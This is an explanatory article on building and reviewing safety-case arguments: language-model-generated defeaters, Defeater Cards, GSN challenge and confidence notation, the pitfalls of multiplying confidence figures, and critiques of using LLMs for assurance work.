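Viger and colleagues at the University of Toronto used a language model to generate the doubts about an argument, which are called defeaters. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, and eight practitioners tried the method while developing safety cases. A good defeater states what is wrong, where in the argument it applies and why it matters. A doubt such as "There might be an unconsidered factor somewhere" is too vague to act on. A more useful example is that the safety case for a car's adaptive cruise control did not consider incorrect sensor inputs, so the test objectives behind one claim might be incomplete.

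About 52% of the generated defeaters gave concrete information on all three points, and only about 5% were beyond repair. Practitioners added about 32% of them to their safety cases. In the user study, about 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from people, so either alone would have missed many.

Bloomfield compared defeaters from ChatGPT and Gemini for a project that had used formal methods to verify its software. The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how many defeaters both models missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and counting the tagged fish in a second catch:

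N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of defeaters on both, and N is the estimated total. If one model lists 30 defeaters, the other lists 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimate is 60. The combined list has 40 defeaters, so about 20 would remain to be found.

The formula assumes the models search independently. Models with similar training data tend to find the same problems, which raises m and makes the estimate too low. The formula also counts a trivial defeater the same as a decisive one. Bloomfield called the project's own estimates "not meaningful" but thought the approach had promise. The defeater Bloomfield considered most important was on neither list, although the models had identified its general class.

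### Recording defeaters on cards

A model can produce hundreds of defeaters in a few minutes, so somebody needs to record which ones engineers accepted, rejected or resolved, and why. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, proposed a standard form for this in June 2026. They drew 16 documentation criteria from 46 publications and arranged the form around six questions:

| Question | What the card records |
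|---|---|
| What? | The affected part of the argument, the doubt and how someone discovered it |
| Why? | The reasoning, its assumptions, and how severe the problem could be |
| Who? | The expertise of the people involved, or the tool that produced the defeater |
| When? | The trigger, the frequency and the stage of the system's life |
| Where? | The affected component and operating conditions |
| How? | The response, evidence that it works, its limits and the remaining risk |

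Each card also has an identifier, version, date and status, so a claim database can store it as a record that points to a claim, an item of evidence or an inference. This keeps the details out of the diagram, where Gohar and colleagues say they would quickly become unwieldy.

In one example, a drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the system can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". The safety case assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one, but according to the card, badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors.

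A completed card can still contain a poor response. The drone card lists partly blocked views and radar clutter among the problem's causes, but its main remedy is to avoid pointing the camera near the sun. That may reduce glare but won't remove radar clutter. The defeater is sensibly marked "open", and the card lists the risk of missed aircraft as unresolved.

Gohar and colleagues published 12 more cards from seven systems but haven't yet tested whether the cards help reviewers. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors record many minor doubts and leave out the serious ones. Counting resolved defeaters would reward this.

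### Drawing a challenge in GSN

GSN's dialectic extension lets authors draw objections in the same diagram as the argument. An objection can be a goal containing a counterclaim or a solution referring to counter-evidence, and it can challenge any element or connection. The author draws the challenge as a dashed line with an open arrowhead pointing at the target, and marks a defeated element or connection with a cross.

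In the refund fragment, the reviewer who noticed the mismatch in hours accepts G13 and G14 but doubts that they establish G12. GSN treats the two support arrows as one connection, so the reviewer cannot challenge just one of them. The author has to insert a strategy, S4, between G12 and the two goals to give the reviewer a single target. The complete set of challenges might then look like this:

| Source | Target | Content |
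|---|---|---|
| Goal CG1 | Strategy S4 | Staff can review a refund after the store has paid it |
| Solution CSn1 | Goal G13 | March incident report: the payment system released 40 refunds early |
| Solution CCSn1 | Solution CSn1 | April repair record: engineers removed the fault that caused the March incident |

CG1 needs its own support, such as a log entry for a refund that staff reviewed after 30 hours. Once it has that, the author puts a cross on S4. CSn1 would defeat G13, but CCSn1 challenges CSn1. If the repair worked, the author crosses out CSn1's challenge and restores G13. S4 remains defeated because repairing the payment system doesn't make staff review refunds sooner.

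If the reviewer attached the first objection to the review log, people reading the diagram might think the log was wrong and replace it with another accurate log.

Authors also have to decide when a challenge becomes a defeat. In the working group's worked example, a challenge defeats its target until someone answers it, but the group also allows authors to treat it as an unresolved doubt. The second option is safer for machine-generated defeaters, because under the first, 200 unread suggestions could cross out elements throughout a sound argument. A database should store "challenged" and "defeated" as separate states.

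Software shouldn't pass defeats up the diagram automatically either. The working group gives an example in which one of three supporting goals fails, but experts judge that the other two still support the parent, though more weakly. This fits poorly with the core rule that supporting goals together establish their parent. The working group leaves such cases to expert judgment and suggests recording the reasons in accompanying text.

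In the working group's review guidance, "undercutting" means challenging an inference, but in its dialectic guidance it means challenging any part of an argument with additional facts. The group acknowledges the inconsistency and plans to resolve it in the next version. Until then, a database that classifies defeaters should define its own terms.

### Arguing that a step is strong enough

A reviewer may have no specific objection to a step and still ask why anyone should trust it. The confidence extension lets the author answer in a separate confidence argument. The author puts a small solid square, called an argument claim point (ACP), on a connection and labels it with a reference to that argument.

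In the refund argument, the step from test conversations to live use depends on A1, the assumption that the test conversations are representative. The author could put the square for ACP1 on the connection from G2 to strategy S2, and use the confidence argument to explain how the store chose the conversations and how their topics compare with those in recent chat records. The working group advises against putting the square below a strategy, because readers couldn't tell whether it applied to one supporting goal or the whole step.

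An ACP can go on a solution or context element as well as on the element's connection to the argument. In the working group's insulin pump example, an ACP on the pump's design document leads to an argument that the document is trustworthy, while one on the document's connection to the safety argument leads to an argument that it describes the pump in use, which a patient might have altered.

For each remaining doubt, the confidence argument covers whether there is evidence of a problem and how much a problem would matter. One doubt is that the word processor corrupted the design document. The answer is that nobody has reported such faults and tests of the finished pump would probably reveal any resulting error. Another doubt is that patients tamper with the pumps. Part of the answer is that nobody has reported this, which is reassuring only if patients or doctors would report it.

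### Why confidence figures don't simply multiply

Neither extension produces a number. Multiplying probabilities upward, as King and colleagues did for AI agents' tasks, works only if the goals are independent.

G8 is the claim that the payment system rejects any refund above $200, and G9 is the claim that every refund goes through that system. Both rely on the same section of the payment audit. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the auditors examined the live system, in which case both claims are true. Otherwise they examined an old copy, and each claim has a separate 50% chance of being true. The probability of each claim is:

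Pr(G8) = Pr(G9) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. But the probability that both are true is:

Pr(G8 ∧ G9) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85

Multiplying the claims' probabilities gives too low an estimate of the chance that all of them are true, because the claims tend to be true or false together. The estimate can also be too high if one claim being true makes another less likely. For example, an assistant strict enough to refuse every unauthorized refund is more likely to refuse some refunds that customers are owed, so the claim that it never pays an unauthorized refund may be true exactly when the claim that it pays every refund owed is false.

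The possible error from multiplying probabilities as if goals were independent grows with the number of goals. If ten goals each have a probability of 95%, the product is about 60%. But if we don't know how the goals depend on one another, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

A correct confidence figure for the supporting goals does not necessarily apply to their parent goal. In the fragment about staff reviews, G13 and G14 could both be certain, and multiplication would then give 100% confidence in G12, which is false. Hobbs also warns about misleading precision. Someone can enter rough estimates such as "about 60%" and "about 75%" and get an overall confidence of 78.73662772635%.

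### Objections from NASA researchers

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA's Langley Research Center, argue that nobody has shown that language models are fit to write or assess assurance arguments. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works on the subject. Eight described a study of how well the method worked, and the two researchers found weaknesses in the tests:

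- Some researchers quizzed models about notations. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing GSN's rules isn't the same as being able to argue that an aircraft is safe.
- Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. Those examples may have been in the training data. They were also small academic examples that left out much of what real certification requires.
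- Comparisons of models or prompts usually measured the output against the same sort of human-written example, so they have the same weaknesses.

In one study, a model "completely identified more than half of all defeaters" for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. This result measures only agreement with a particular list, and nobody knows how many defeaters a good list should contain.

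Graydon and Lehman's more lasting objection concerns the people who supervise the model. Finding faults in a finished argument is a different task from writing one, and the researchers say nobody knows how well people do it. Engineers given a plausible draft might be tempted to take shortcuts. The savings may also be small, because "the thinking is the hard part" and a model mainly saves typing. The researchers suggest comparing models with cheaper kinds of help, such as argument patterns or a checklist of common defeaters.

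These criticisms date from May 2025. The researchers describe models as repeating patterns from their training data without knowing when they apply, which badly underestimates the models of late 2026. The question about supervision is still open, though, because a stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for a tired reviewer to spot.

Viger avoids part of this problem by using models only to raise doubts about an argument, called defeaters. If an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, a model might answer that infrared sensors make it safe, even though the car has none. An engineer who believes this gains false confidence. A model that only raises doubts might suggest that the infrared sensors could fail, and the engineer would lose a minute dismissing the suggestion. Viger therefore argues that invented defeaters lead to excessive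 caution, not danger, and presents the method as a supplement to engineers' own search for defeaters.

The argument is strong for any single suggestion but weaker for the list as a whole. An engineer who sees 60 doubts may assume that the model has found everything important, and stop looking. Bloomfield warns that too many suggestions can hide the key issue and replace actual thinking. Engineers can guard against this by writing down their own doubts before they see the model's. Viger's practitioners likewise found the generated defeaters especially useful as a check after a first pass.

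### Whether diagrams help reviewers or just persuade them

A generated GSN diagram looks equally finished whether its evidence is good or bad. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns against treating a safety case as a paperwork exercise. People tend to write such cases after the system is complete, when they already want to conclude that it is safe, and the documents end up as "shelf-ware". Software that can draw a complete argument overnight makes such cases easier to produce.

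GSN may encourage the same bias, because the author begins with the claim that the system is safe and looks for support. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the choice of notation affects how people structure their arguments. Hobbs later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. It did not examine how well reviewers find faults in the arguments.

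The closest evidence about readers comes from security. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi describe experiments in which master's students understood security risks better from tables than from icon-based diagrams. GSN boxes contain full sentences, so the result may not apply to them, but it is a reason not to assume that a diagram is always clearer. Reviewers of a machine-generated argument can easily have both a diagram and a table, since the claim table already exists.

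Researchers could measure directly how the format affects reviewers by planting the same faults in an argument and giving it to different groups as a GSN diagram, a table or prose. They would count the faults each group found and ask how confident the reviewers were in the argument. If the reviewers given the diagram were more confident but found no more faults than the others, the diagram would have raised their confidence more than the evidence justified.
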